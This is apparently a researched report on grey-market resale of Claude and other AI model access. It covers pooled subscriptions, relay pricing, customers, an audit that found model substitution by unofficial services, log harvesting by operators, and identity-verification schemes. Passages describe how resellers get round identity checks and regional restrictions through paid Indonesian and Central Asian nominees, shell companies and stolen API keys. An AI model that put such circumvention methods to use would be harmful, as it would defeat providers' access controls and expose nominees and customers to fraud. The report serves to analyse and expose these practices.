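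Counting accounts would not settle the matter either, because some carry much more traffic than others. Google's investigators found a thief who supplied stolen keys to a resale service and made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). At list prices, 125 fully used $200 Claude plans supply about that much usage in a month.

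A low price doesn't show where a reseller's access comes from either. The same resale service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription, and Google's researchers concluded from the gap that it could profit only with stolen keys. But four customers at $60 bring in $240, which more than covers a $200 plan, and that plan may well be enough for all four if none of them is a heavy user. The thief is therefore much better evidence that the service used stolen keys than its price is.

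### A service built on credits

Okta, which sells login and identity software, published a study in 2026 that shows how resale works without subscriptions. Its researchers found a service offering Claude models at 5–15% of the official price per token. Amazon's cloud business, which also sells access to Claude, gave new accounts a $100 bonus credit. The operators explained on the service's website that they collected accounts with this credit, pooled them and sent each customer's request through one of them.

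A mistake in the website's setup let Okta see that the service had 881 registered users, 872 of them marked active. The count does not show how much anyone used or paid. Okta infers that the operators probably obtained the accounts through fraudulent registration, and it is hard to see how else one business could keep getting new-customer bonuses.

Such a service needs many accounts because each brings in little money and its credit doesn't renew. A $100 credit sold at 5–15% of list price brings in $5 to $15, and the operator has to obtain the account for less than that. Replacing one fully used $200 Claude plan for a month would take 80 of these accounts, or 40 if each also earned the second $100 that Amazon offered for completing certain tasks. Better sign-up checks would hurt this business much more than they would hurt a pool of paid subscriptions. Okta, which sells such checks, recommends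 them.

The service also sold flat monthly plans that capped the number of prompts. These plans looked like subscriptions, although no actual subscription backed them.

The operator of a second service, with fewer than 1,000 users, said its discount came from startup credits. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits and Anthropic up to $100,000, so one successful application could be worth thousands of trial accounts. An example in the service's documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but the identifier did not appear in any response when Okta tested the service. The main evidence for the credits is therefore the operator's own description.

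### What resellers charge

Qian reports a usual price of one yuan for each dollar of official usage, or about 15 US cents at the exchange rate in Cheng's article. This 85% discount is within the 70–90% range that Qian gives, though the price is slightly higher than the "10% of the official price" that the same article also mentions.

Lenhard's article miscalculates the value of a package that sold $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. It describes this as "roughly $0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which would mean the buyer paid more than seven times the official price. The figure comes from dividing 425 by 3,333, which gives 0.13 *yuan* per dollar of credit. At 15 cents to the yuan, the package cost about $64, or 1.9 cents per dollar of credit, so each dollar spent bought about $52 of usage. The corrected figure also fits the rest of the article, in which the ten cheapest relays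 have median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%.

On SemiAnalysis's June figures, a reseller who buys a $200 Claude plan and uses all of it pays 2.5 cents per dollar of usage. Selling all of that usage at 15 cents per dollar brings in $1,200. The reseller recovers the $200 after selling $1,333 of usage, less than three-quarters of one week's allowance. Phone numbers, servers and payment fees add to the costs, but an account can evidently pay for itself even if Anthropic bans it within days. At 1.9 cents, selling all of the plan's usage brings in about $153, so the reseller loses money.

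A seller at that price must have a source cheaper than an honestly bought $200 Claude plan, or another way to make money. Stolen cards or free credits would lower the seller's costs. The seller could also substitute a cheaper model or sell the customers' logs, which Qian thinks the lowest prices depend on. The package may also have been a loss-making offer to attract customers. The credit may also buy less than its stated value, because gateway software lets the operator multiply the charge for each request before deducting it from the balance. With a multiplier of two, $3,333 of credit buys half as much as it appears to.

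Customers do not always choose the cheapest relay. A LessWrong post, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens on the most reputable relays, compared with $4.20 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested, ten charged the official price or more, though the researchers chose those ten deliberately, so they do not show how common such relays are. Customers may use them because payment is convenient or because the provider does not serve their country.

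### Families, teams, aggregators and rented accounts

Two parents and a teenager who share one ChatGPT login are breaking OpenAI's rule that each person should have their own account, but they aren't pooling accounts, relaying requests or selling access. OpenAI loses at most two subscriptions, and the shared usage limit keeps that loss small.

A small company whose five programmers share one engineer's $200 plan is closer to the resale trade. If they install a gateway to share it, their requests reach the provider in much the same way as a relay customer's, and the provider may lose sales to a business that would otherwise pay for metered access. But the colleagues know whose account it is, and the engineer can be held responsible for what they do with it. This is account sharing for commercial use, which breaches the terms but isn't resale. It would become resale if the engineer charged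 another company for access.

A person can also pool accounts solely for their own use. One Chinese entrepreneur told Cheng that his work typically takes up the capacity of six or seven Claude Max plans. A provider that looked only for accounts being used together could not tell him from a small reseller.

OpenRouter is the hardest case for any technical definition of account pooling, because it too can send many customers' requests through shared credentials. It reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users, according to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five open-source gateways, and none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. Sometimes a gateway cannot separate every customer. Anthropic, for example, separates cached text by workspace and allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more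 than 100 customers on one such organisation has to put some of them in the same workspace.

Pooling credentials can leak information even on a lawful service. Sun and colleagues sent a long text from one OpenRouter account, then sent it again from another to see whether the provider reported it as already cached. This happened for 12 of the 28 models tested, so one customer could learn that someone else had sent a particular document. Since OpenRouter is lawful, the grey market can't be defined by pooled credentials or the privacy risks they create. Unlike grey-market resellers, OpenRouter has the providers' agreement and pays for what its customers use, but neither difference is visible in a single request.

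Renting out an individual account may not require a relay. Cheng found a storefront that charged $80 a month for Claude Pro, which officially costs $20, plus a one-time $20 for identity verification. One of the people involved described it as a rental that both the customer and the person who registered the account could use. The same shop charged $180 for Max, which is $80 more than the current Max plan, or $20 less than the $200 plan if the shop was still using that plan's old name. Cheng found no verifiable reviews or figures on how long the accounts lasted.

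Resellers offer both access for people who can't sign up directly and usage at below API prices. A customer who pays $80 for a $20 plan is paying for access, because anyone who could sign up directly would do so. A relay that sells a dollar of usage for 15 cents also appeals to a developer in California who can open an account. One purchase can involve both access and a discount. Anthropic's largest plan has ten times Pro's weekly allowance, so on the June figures Pro would be worth about $800 a month at API prices, and a customer who paid $80 and used all of it would pay 10 cents per dollar of usage. If Anthropic ended flat pricing, that discount would disappear, but people in China would still need somebody else's name to open an account.

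## Who buys resold access, and what they receive

Nobody has surveyed the relays' customers. Qian, drawing on informal conversations, gives the broadest description of them: professors and students, tech workers, independent developers, hobbyists and companies. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes startups, researchers and enthusiasts, many of whom consider Claude the best AI assistant in the world. There is firmer evidence that some of these groups buy access, but very little that ordinary large companies do.

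### Developers and small firms

The best-documented buyer is Xiaopai Liu, the founder of an AI image generator called Raphael AI, whom Cheng interviewed for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. Liu has four employees and says his products have just over ten million monthly users combined. He uses six or seven Claude Max plans for his own work and, by his count, has lost almost 20 accounts to bans. He had registered some of them himself and bought the rest from account sellers. For a while, he bought another whenever he lost one.

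Liu, who told Cheng "I'm here to make money," judges a model by how often he has to step in. One OpenAI model left about five problems a week unsolved, while the Claude model he was using left one. He said some of these problems would stump a programmer earning 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) a month. Seven of Anthropic's $200 plans cost $1,400 a month at the official price, so the accounts are a bargain for him even with frequent replacements.

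But Liu may not stay a customer. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon found the cause of a fault that Claude had failed to diagnose, and he has since added three Gemini accounts. If he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead.

Liu buys whole accounts for his own work. Other small firms build resold access into their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes, for example, a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the people. These personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages over two weeks in April 2026. The studio relied on Chinese resellers to supply and rotate its access, and running such a service by hand through a few personal accounts would have been hard.

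### Researchers, and buyers who resell

Some academic projects use unofficial services to reach language models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, researchers at CISPA, a German information-security centre, examined the public code of 2,113 papers accepted in 2024 at two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL. A program that uses a model normally contains the address of the server it calls, so they searched the code for these addresses. Ninety-two of the projects used a language model's API, and 21 of those 92 (23%) called at least one unofficial service.

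The researchers then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the same addresses, which led them to more papers and services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They counted only services that sold access on their own credentials and did not disclose where it came from, which excluded OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. An address in the code shows that somebody set up the program to use the service, but the published results may have come from elsewhere.

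Anthropic found a resale platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. A separate relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

Some buyers are resellers. The broker who supplies relay and pool operators told Cheng that he negotiates a rate for their bulk orders and charges individuals more because they take up more of his time. One of CISPA's 17 services drew on more than 54 upstream suppliers and labelled the origins of some as undisclosed. Another, run by a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university, marked some of its models as coming from unknown sources. Students who used it could not have found out whose account was used for their requests, and the laboratory may not have known either.

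### Do large companies buy pooled consumer plans?

Qian mentions enterprises that send internal work through relays, but gives no names or numbers. Press reports about named companies mostly describe other ways of getting access.

The Financial Times reported in July 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees reached the accounts through the company's intranet, which connects to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance did not provide access itself, but five employees said engineers could expense personal subscriptions. The engineers connected through VPNs, and other companies used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude on Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms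 Bypass Claude Ban*. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

Ant had corporate accounts, the Azure customers went through Microsoft's cloud, and ByteDance's engineers each used a personal consumer plan, so none of these routes involves a pooled consumer plan.

Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that when Anthropic extended its ban to majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025, it said groups were already using them to get around its restrictions. The Financial Times's findings suggest that the practice continued after the new rule. Anthropic told the newspaper that it is the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). If so,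 a subsidiary in Singapore that breaks Anthropic's rules could be a legitimate customer of OpenAI. Amazon told Reuters that Anthropic's licence also prohibits access to Claude in China through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service.

Resellers also reportedly obtain enterprise contracts from Anthropic or Amazon through shell companies they have registered in the United States, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. The evidence is third-hand, because IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a South Korean newspaper's account, which draws on the October investigation by The Information. If the shell company belongs to the reseller, as this account describes, a business that buys from a relay could receive capacity from an enterprise contract without knowing it.

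IANS also reports "tens of thousands" of resellers in China but gives no method for the count, so the number is at best a rough estimate. Team Cymru's figure of 80,000 relays cannot confirm it, because that figure refers to servers, not businesses.

The strongest evidence that large companies use pooled accounts is about AI developers. Anthropic attributes two pools to Alibaba, the first with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests rival companies used the same relay networks. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 accounts. Anthropic does not say how many of these were consumer subscriptions. In the dating-app case, it banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations", which sound more like business accounts than consumer subscriptions.

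It does specify that the life-science platform used consumer subscriptions. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days and was soon using subscriptions registered to new identities to develop the service.

The enterprise claim requires that companies buy from relays and that those relays supply subscription capacity. Anthropic's cases support the first condition, at least for AI developers and one app studio. Team Cymru's scan supports the second, since most of the relays it found ran software that converts subscriptions into API access. But no source shows both for any one named company, and the claim is plausible but unproven for ordinary large businesses. A company with a foreign subsidiary also has good reason to prefer a corporate account, because a relay's operator can read the company's source code.

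### What the CISPA audit found

The CISPA researchers tested three of their 17 services between September and December 2025. (Qian mistakenly writes that they audited all 17.) They picked popular, publicly accessible services that offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models on each service, none of them a Claude model, and put the same questions to the official APIs.

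In the best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of MedQA questions correctly through the official API and about 37.00% through the three services. MedQA's questions are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one run of 1,273 questions, the official API got 1,067 right and the most popular service got 470. The model also scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services on a test of legal reasoning.

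Most other differences were smaller. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the three services averaged 2.64, 6.46 and 9.81 points below the official APIs. The worst service scored about 40 points lower in mathematics on two reasoning models, though someone using it for simple questions might never have noticed.

The researchers used a fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, to identify the model behind each service. It sends chosen prompts, compares the replies with those of 60 known models, and picks the closest as the match. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely.

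| Model ordered | Closest match, service A | Closest match, service E | Closest match, service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, but loose | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct, but loose | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
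| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, but loose | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only four of the eleven mismatches fit the usual idea of model substitution, in which the customer pays for a well-known model and gets a small, freely available one from another developer. In two more, a reasoning model appears to have been swapped for its non-reasoning counterpart. In another four, the customer appears to have received a larger or newer model than the one ordered. A reseller has little to gain from that, so careless routing or an error in the test seems more likely than fraud.

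Even the GPT-5 result is uncertain. Two services' versions matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics. The gap between those two models should be far larger. The tool can only match answers to models in its reference set, and the match was loose, so the answers may have come from a stronger model that the researchers had not included.

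Test error is unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches. The researchers tried LLMmap on six servers of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. It was right 96% of the time and had a false alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, testing 24 combinations with no substitution would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. A second method, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. On the researchers' own servers, it missed almost a fifth of the substitutions.

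The well-known medical result shows that a buyer can get the right model and still get much worse answers. Qian cites it as evidence of substitution, but Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services. The researchers suspect that the services used the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. Each service agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. Such similar figures suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled differently from Google.

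The audit provides little evidence about today's cheapest Claude relays. One of the three services charged about 28% less than the official price for OpenAI's models, another charged the official price and the third charged 9% more, whereas discounts on Claude often exceed 85%. Price did not predict accuracy in the audit, but three sellers are too few to show that it never does. The researchers also warn that services change suppliers without notice, so a good result one month may not hold the next.

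### What it means for research

A paper that reports how GPT-5 performs is misleading if another model produced the answers, and its authors and readers may be unable to tell. This is a particular problem for safety research. The CISPA researchers tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Under one of them, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.67 to 0.68 on the unofficial services. Anyone who tested the model through those services would have reported it as safer than it is. For GPT-5-mini, one service had a higher harmfulness score than the official model, at 0.04 compared with 0.02.

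None of this shows that any of the 187 papers is wrong. The researchers tested the services, not the papers' findings, and they do not treat using an unofficial service as misconduct in itself. They estimate that re-running 30% of the papers, a share used for illustration, would cost a modest $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. However, any errors may already have spread to later work that cites them.

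They recommend official access wherever possible. Researchers without it should fingerprint a service before using it, keep testing it during the experiment, and publish its address and the dates of use. They also suggest that co-authors in supported regions run the queries on the official API, which would avoid the problem altogether.

### Who keeps the prompts and code

A relay operator can read and keep both the requests and the answers. With a coding agent, these can include a company's source code, the model's failed attempts and the version that worked. Such records are useful for training other models because they show how to solve real engineering problems. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say the cheap tokens only bring in customers and the real profit comes from the logs. Others warn that operators could use what they read for fraud or blackmail.

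In May, Qian could not verify that operators were systematically collecting and selling logs, or establish who was buying them. Her evidence was developers' claims and several datasets of Claude's reasoning that were circulating on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with no clear source. In September, Anthropic said that Chinese AI labs buy transcripts from resellers, including relay operators, who often save them without their customers' knowledge. It named SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, as a buyer.

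Anthropic identifies a buyer, SenseTime, which Qian's account did not, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries such as third-party apps and routing services, so the original source may not have been a relay. Anthropic gives no prices or volumes for these purchases. It was well placed to know about them, though, because SenseTime used Claude to write the software that prepared the training data.

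An AI lab can also collect logs by running a relay itself. Anthropic says that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set one up through a shell company. The relay offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic infers that it exists to gather training data. Nobody knows what share of relay operators sell their logs, but customers would be wise to assume that somebody may want them.

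Model substitution can also affect people who avoid relays. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. One engineer who thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

### Inflated bills and lost access

A low price per token does not guarantee a low bill. A relay loses some or all of the caching discount when it switches accounts. For the 50-step coding task described earlier, losing the whole discount would raise the list price of the input from $3.92 to $29.50. A relay charging 15% of the list price would then bill $4.43, more than the official price with caching. Relays that switch less often would lose less of the discount. An operator can also inflate the token count deliberately, and Qian notes that outsiders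 can hardly tell the difference.

Access can also end without warning. Two of the 17 services CISPA studied closed while the researchers were measuring them, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, so a customer with money left in an account may have nobody to pursue.

Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher with a doctorate from MIT, paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude account after two of his were banned. The reseller gave him a Google login for it, but somebody had already changed the password, so he could not use the account. He was offered a refund after he complained publicly on X, but had not received it when Cheng published the story.

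## What identity checks prove, and how they fail

A resold account usually involves at least two people, one who opened it and one who uses it. A provider can learn a great deal about the person who opened the account without knowing anything about the person who uses it.

### Four questions about an account holder

Suppose a woman in Surabaya, Indonesia, opens a Claude account with her own identity card and her own face. She then gives the login to a broker, who sells it to a relay in Shenzhen. A provider could ask four separate questions about this account:

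1. Does the person named on the card exist?
2. Is the applicant that person?
3. Is the same person using the account now?
4. For whom is the account holder acting?

A person can open an account under her own name for a relay operator she has never met. If the provider checks only her card and her face, both checks can be accurate while someone the provider hasn't identified uses the account.

The usual checks help with different questions.

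| Check | What a pass shows | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Email code | Someone can read messages sent to that address | None of the four |
| Phone code | Someone could receive a message at that number on that day | Weak evidence that the person exists |
| Payment card | The card issuer accepted the charge | Weak evidence that the person exists, if the issuer identified the cardholder |
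| Internet address | The last server in the connection appears to be in a certain place | None of the four, though it is a clue to location |
| Proof of home address | A bill or record links a name to a place | That the person exists, and where they may live |
| Photo ID alone | The applicant has a document that looks genuine | That the person exists |
| Document-and-selfie check | The face in front of the camera matches the document | That the person exists and is the applicant |
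| Company ownership | Certain people or firms own or control the business | For whom a company is acting |

None of these checks shows who is using the account a week later.

Phone numbers show how weak the simpler checks are. Anthropic limits each number to three Claude accounts (*Verify your phone number*), so a merchant who wants 300 accounts needs 100 numbers. This makes bulk registration more expensive, but a number identifies its user only if someone recorded the right name at activation. Indonesia uses facial recognition to check this, yet the recorded name can still be wrong. The OECD's *Biometric SIM Card Registration Misuse Causes Consumer Harm in Indonesia* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes sellers who activated SIM cards with their own data before selling them, so tracing one of those numbers would lead to the seller.

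A document-and-selfie check is much stronger evidence. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* explains that the selfie is meant to confirm that the person presenting the document also holds the account. It can confirm this only for the few minutes the check takes, because the account holder can hand over the password afterwards.

The online marketplace Carousell had a similar problem in Singapore, where the law requires it to verify sellers against government records. It began in July 2024 with a pilot covering selected high-risk sellers and advertisers. When the pilot ended in June 2025, Carousell promised further safeguards to stop people using verified accounts for scams (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code*, 2025), so the government evidently did not think verifying sellers had been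 enough.

### What banks ask after the account is open

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that banking, insurance, healthcare and the public sector have long required document checks, or equally strong checks, for high-risk transactions. Banks follow the document check with further checks.

Anti-money-laundering rules also require a bank to identify the beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. If a lawyer opens an account for a client, the bank has to ask about the client even if the lawyer's passport is genuine.

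Banks must also carry out continuing due diligence, which means keeping a customer's details up to date and comparing the account's transactions with what they know about the customer. If a student's account receives forty transfers a day from strangers, the bank will probably question her, even if her passport passed the check when she opened the account.

A one-time check at sign-up includes neither of these. To come close to what a bank does, a model provider would have to ask what an account is for and who else will use it, then compare the answers with how the account is later used.

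Anthropic's rules for companies are its closest equivalent to a beneficial-ownership test. Since September 2025 they have excluded firms more than half owned by people or organisations in unsupported regions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the version in force since 12 November 2026 also excludes firms that people or organisations in those regions control, a change Anthropic called a clarification of its existing policy.

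Control matters because an owner's share can shrink along a chain of companies. Suppose a fund in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dubai. Multiplying the stakes gives the fund 36% of the software firm, which is less than half. But the fund can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the software firm's other owners. A test of control would therefore exclude the software firm, even though a test based only on multiplied shares would let it in.

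Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to help the company verify their "use of the Services" as well as their identity. Banks similarly ask customers what an account is for. It is harder to ask an individual subscriber this, because no company register would show that the woman in Surabaya is acting for a relay.

Banks have not solved this problem either. Criminals pay ordinary people to open accounts and pass money through them, and many of these "money mules" pass the bank's checks. A bank can at least see where the money came from and where it went, while a model provider sees the requests from an account but has no record of who paid the account holder for the login.

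### Anthropic's document-and-selfie checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot to do so.

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask users to verify their identity when they access "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Most checks take less than five minutes, and a user whose photo is blurred can try again.

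Anthropic "may" also ask the user to take a live selfie. Without one, the check can't distinguish the document's owner from someone who has borrowed it.

Anthropic has described what triggers a check in several ways. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quoted a spokesperson in April as saying the checks applied to a "small number of cases" in which activity suggested fraud or abuse. In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said they were for accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that, by November, unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region could trigger a check.

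Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of two versions of the help page, shows that only the instructions for appeals changed substantively in the first of these intervals. Suspicion seems to prompt most checks. But the page also mentions routine ones, and Anthropic invites Ultra subscribers to verify in return for removing their five-hour limit, so a request for a document is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

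Selective checks spare most ordinary subscribers from showing a passport. They also help pool operators, who need a verified identity only for the accounts Anthropic selects. If Anthropic checks one account in four, a $20 verification costs the operator an average of $5 per account.

#### The July privacy policy and the data

Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June that took effect on 8 July (PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026)). The policy put into writing the document checks that had begun in April, and added a category called "Verification Data". It applies only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Team, Enterprise and API customers have separate terms.

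The data can include a scan of the identity document, a selfie and a facial geometry template, which is a numerical description that software can use to compare faces. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) notes that the policy allows checks "in certain circumstances" without specifying them.

An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it decides how the data is used and how long it is kept. Anthropic's staff can view records on Persona's platform, for instance when reviewing an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy or store the images. Persona may use the data for verification and to improve its fraud prevention, and Anthropic says it does not train models on the data. According to the help page, the data will be deleted within limits Anthropic has set, but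 the page does not list those limits.

Anthropic's age check collects much less. Another company, Yoti, runs the check and deletes the user's image and personal data as soon as it is done. *Age assurance on Claude* says Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. That is enough to check age, but it would be less useful against resale, because a provider that received only a pass could not tell whether the same person had verified fifty accounts.

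Forrester expects document checks to make it easier to link a user's accounts and track their activity. A ban can then apply to a person instead of an email address, which is probably the most useful thing a document check offers against pooling. However, Anthropic's help page mentions no limit on how many accounts one document can verify, although the company does limit how many accounts one phone number can verify.

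#### The November extension

On 8 October Anthropic announced an updated usage policy, effective 12 November, alongside its separate policy on supported regions (Anthropic, *2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). The new rules forbid reselling Claude without authorisation or acting as an agent for access to it, according to the Hong Kong report *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊* (HK01).

Users reported a new round of identity prompts on 11 November, including some who had paid for a year or more. One said that Anthropic approved an account on 31 October, reviewed it again on 12 November and then closed it. If the report is accurate, Anthropic has started to check some people more than once, which is a step towards what banks do. The company had released no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders cannot tell how common repeat checks are.

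Anthropic may ban an account even after its user passes an identity check. The reasons listed on its help page include repeated policy violations, use by someone under 18, and opening the account from an unsupported location.

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that several Russian passport holders complained in late October that they had lost their accounts after verifying them. One was a paying subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Others were in Georgia and Armenia. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no verified evidence that nationality alone was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules do not exclude Russian citizens. EconoTimes describes some users who lost access after showing a Chinese passport and others who kept it.

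Whatever the reason for these bans, a passport is poor evidence of whether someone meets Anthropic's rules. Those rules concern where people are and who controls their company, whereas a passport shows citizenship. If Anthropic treated a Russian or Chinese passport as a sign of location, it would shut out emigrants who live in supported countries and still not stop a relay in Shenzhen that used Indonesian identities.

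### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's main identity check is Verified Organization, which it introduced for its API in April 2025. Passing the check gives business customers and developers access to its more advanced models. Someone from the organisation presents a government ID from a country that the API supports, and at launch each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). An OpenAI help page lists reasons for refusal, such as details that do not match the organisation or a portrait that does not match the selfie.

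Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* interprets this as a way to tie each developer to a single organisation. The 90-day rule makes nominees harder to reuse, since one person could verify only four or five organisations in a year. But it does little to stop the resale of flat-price subscriptions, because API organisations pay for every token. It also doesn't stop someone who steals a verified organisation's API key, since the thief never has to show a document.

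Consumers face lighter checks. Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that ChatGPT did not require the kind of verification Anthropic had introduced. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for a government ID to make sure they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions. Persona also supplies ChatGPT's age checks.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also reviewed outside services that connect users directly to its models, including routers and gateways. These partners must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This comes closer to checking whom an account holder is acting for, because an approved gateway has declared that it serves other people. The review does not cover a relay that never applies for approval and sends its requests through ordinary consumer accounts.

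Google's Gemini had no comparable document check in April 2026 either, according to Help Net Security. Whether Google has added one since is unclear.

### The nominees

The woman in Surabaya is a made-up example of a real arrangement. In December 2026 Cheng described how Chinese resellers pay Indonesians to open Claude accounts, buy subscriptions and complete identity checks.

A 24-year-old whom the article calls Victoria saw an offer of work on X in early November. The poster added her to a group chat, where she received an email address, a payment card, and instructions to open an account and subscribe. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about $1), which she put at 3% of her monthly income. She never found out who would use the account. Because the email address and card came from the brokers, Anthropic would have learned nothing from them about Victoria or the eventual user.

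Azwa, a university student, completed one of these jobs and then recruited others. Each job paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), of which the recruit got 30,000 and Azwa 20,000. She estimates she invited about 20 people, which would have earned her at most 400,000 rupiah. Some of the payment cards did not work. A face check appeared on some devices, and if it failed, the job ended.

Other recruiters looked for people in person. One advertised a 1,500 km motorcycle trip from Bali to Sumatra to collect accounts. Cheng matched one shot from the team's footage to a river bend in East Java and traced a photograph to a restaurant on Sumatra, which confirms at least part of the route. But as HK01 notes, pictures of villagers with phones do not prove that anyone completed a sale, and the interviews with Victoria and Azwa are better evidence that people do this work and get paid.

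On 8 November, Siberaman, an Indonesian cybersecurity site, found 16 sellers offering to get customers through Claude's identity checks, with 28 listings between them. A price-tracking site showed 17 of the offers as in stock, with prices starting at 65 yuan, or a little under $10. One seller offered a choice of identities from Bangladesh, the Philippines, Kenya or Indonesia, and warned that accounts might be banned immediately after passing the check, with no refund. Siberaman could not confirm that any of the offers had led to a completed deal.

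Nominees also come from outside Indonesia. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude*, a Russian tabloid report that relies on a Telegram channel, describes middlemen who recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek workers at building sites and other businesses. The middlemen charge Russian users 4,000 to 5,000 roubles for a check and pay the workers a small part of the fee. This is the same method Cheng describes, though the evidence here is weaker.

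#### An older trade in verified faces

People have been selling ways past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks for at least seven years, so brokers did not have to invent the business for Claude. In 2019 Chinese reporters watched an investor in Beijing pay 600 yuan (about $90) for somebody else's documents to join a token sale. In 2021 a security researcher described a group that paid freelancers $5 to $10 for each exchange account they verified and handed over. By 2024 recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering 25,000 to 30,000 rupiah per check for the exchange Bybit.

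Some of the people who passed identity checks for crypto exchange accounts now do the same for Claude accounts. A member of the travelling team wrote that villagers the team had recruited had been "doing Bybit last year", referring to the crypto exchange. A broker who takes orders from relay and pool operators told Cheng that he already used most of his overseas workers for crypto exchanges.

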